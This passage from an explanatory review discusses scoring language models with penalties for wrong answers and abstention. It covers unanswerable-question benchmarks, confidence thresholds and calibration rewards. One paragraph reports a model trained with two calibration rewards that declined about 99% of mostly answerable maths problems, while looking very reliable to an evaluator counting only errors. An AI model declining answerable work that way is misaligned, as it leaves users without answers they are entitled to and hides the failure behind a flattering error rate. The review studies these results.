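*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so every question is unanswerable. A model that always declines would get a perfect score, just as a classifier that rejects every input would on a test of random pixels. A model may also decline because it never knew the original answer, so the main analysis includes only questions that the model answered correctly every time when the correct option was present.

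### Objections to fixed penalties

The most common objection is that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift can be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues make this point themselves in the 2026 article. They respond that evaluators should state the penalty and test several values, since even an arbitrary value gives every model the same task. This works for comparing models, but it does not determine which penalty a hospital should use. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore separates benchmark scoring from the decision to deploy a product, where the actual costs of medical or legal errors arise. Using one penalty per question also treats all wrong answers to that question alike, a simplification Kalai and colleagues acknowledged in 2025.

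A second objection is that models may not be able to act on a stated penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that an incentive does not give a model knowledge of its own accuracy. But models sometimes have this knowledge and fail to use it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that as the penalty rises, models state much the same confidence, which still ranks their answers well, but they do not decline as often as the penalty warrants. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it would decline as question difficulty or the other factors tested. That experiment stated no threshold, so the two findings are compatible. Confidence may determine which questions a model declines first, while the stated penalty has too little effect on how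 many it declines.

A developer can avoid this problem by asking the model for an answer and a confidence, then applying the threshold in separate software, so the model doesn't have to take the penalty into account. But for users who talk to a chatbot directly, testing how the model responds to a stated penalty is closer to actual use.

Others doubt that one model can handle every penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the target at random during training and failed to produce a consistent strategy. It also cites an argument that a model's limited capacity prevents it from doing well at every penalty. The task is simple in theory, because the best policy compares the same probability p with a different threshold for each target. But p is hard to learn accurately enough, particularly near 0.9 or above, where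 small errors change many decisions.

Penalties used as a training signal can also make a model decline too often. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration of large language models* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with two standard rewards for accurate confidence. With either reward, the model went from declining 3% of the problems to declining about 99%, including nearly all the easy ones. With a different logarithmic reward, it declined fewer than 1%. These rewards differ from a fixed penalty, and the third result shows that the excessive declining was avoidable. Still, an evaluator who counted only wrong answers would have mistaken the first two models for very reliable ones.

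Stating the penalty does not specify the share of questions that are unanswerable, and p, the probability that the model's answer is correct, depends on that share. Suppose a model would be right with probability 0.8 if a question has an answer, and the target is 0.75. If all such questions are answerable, the model should answer. If one in ten is unanswerable, p falls to 0.72 and the model should decline, even though the question and the penalty are the same. An evaluator can state the share in the prompt too, but users seldom know how many of their questions have no answer.
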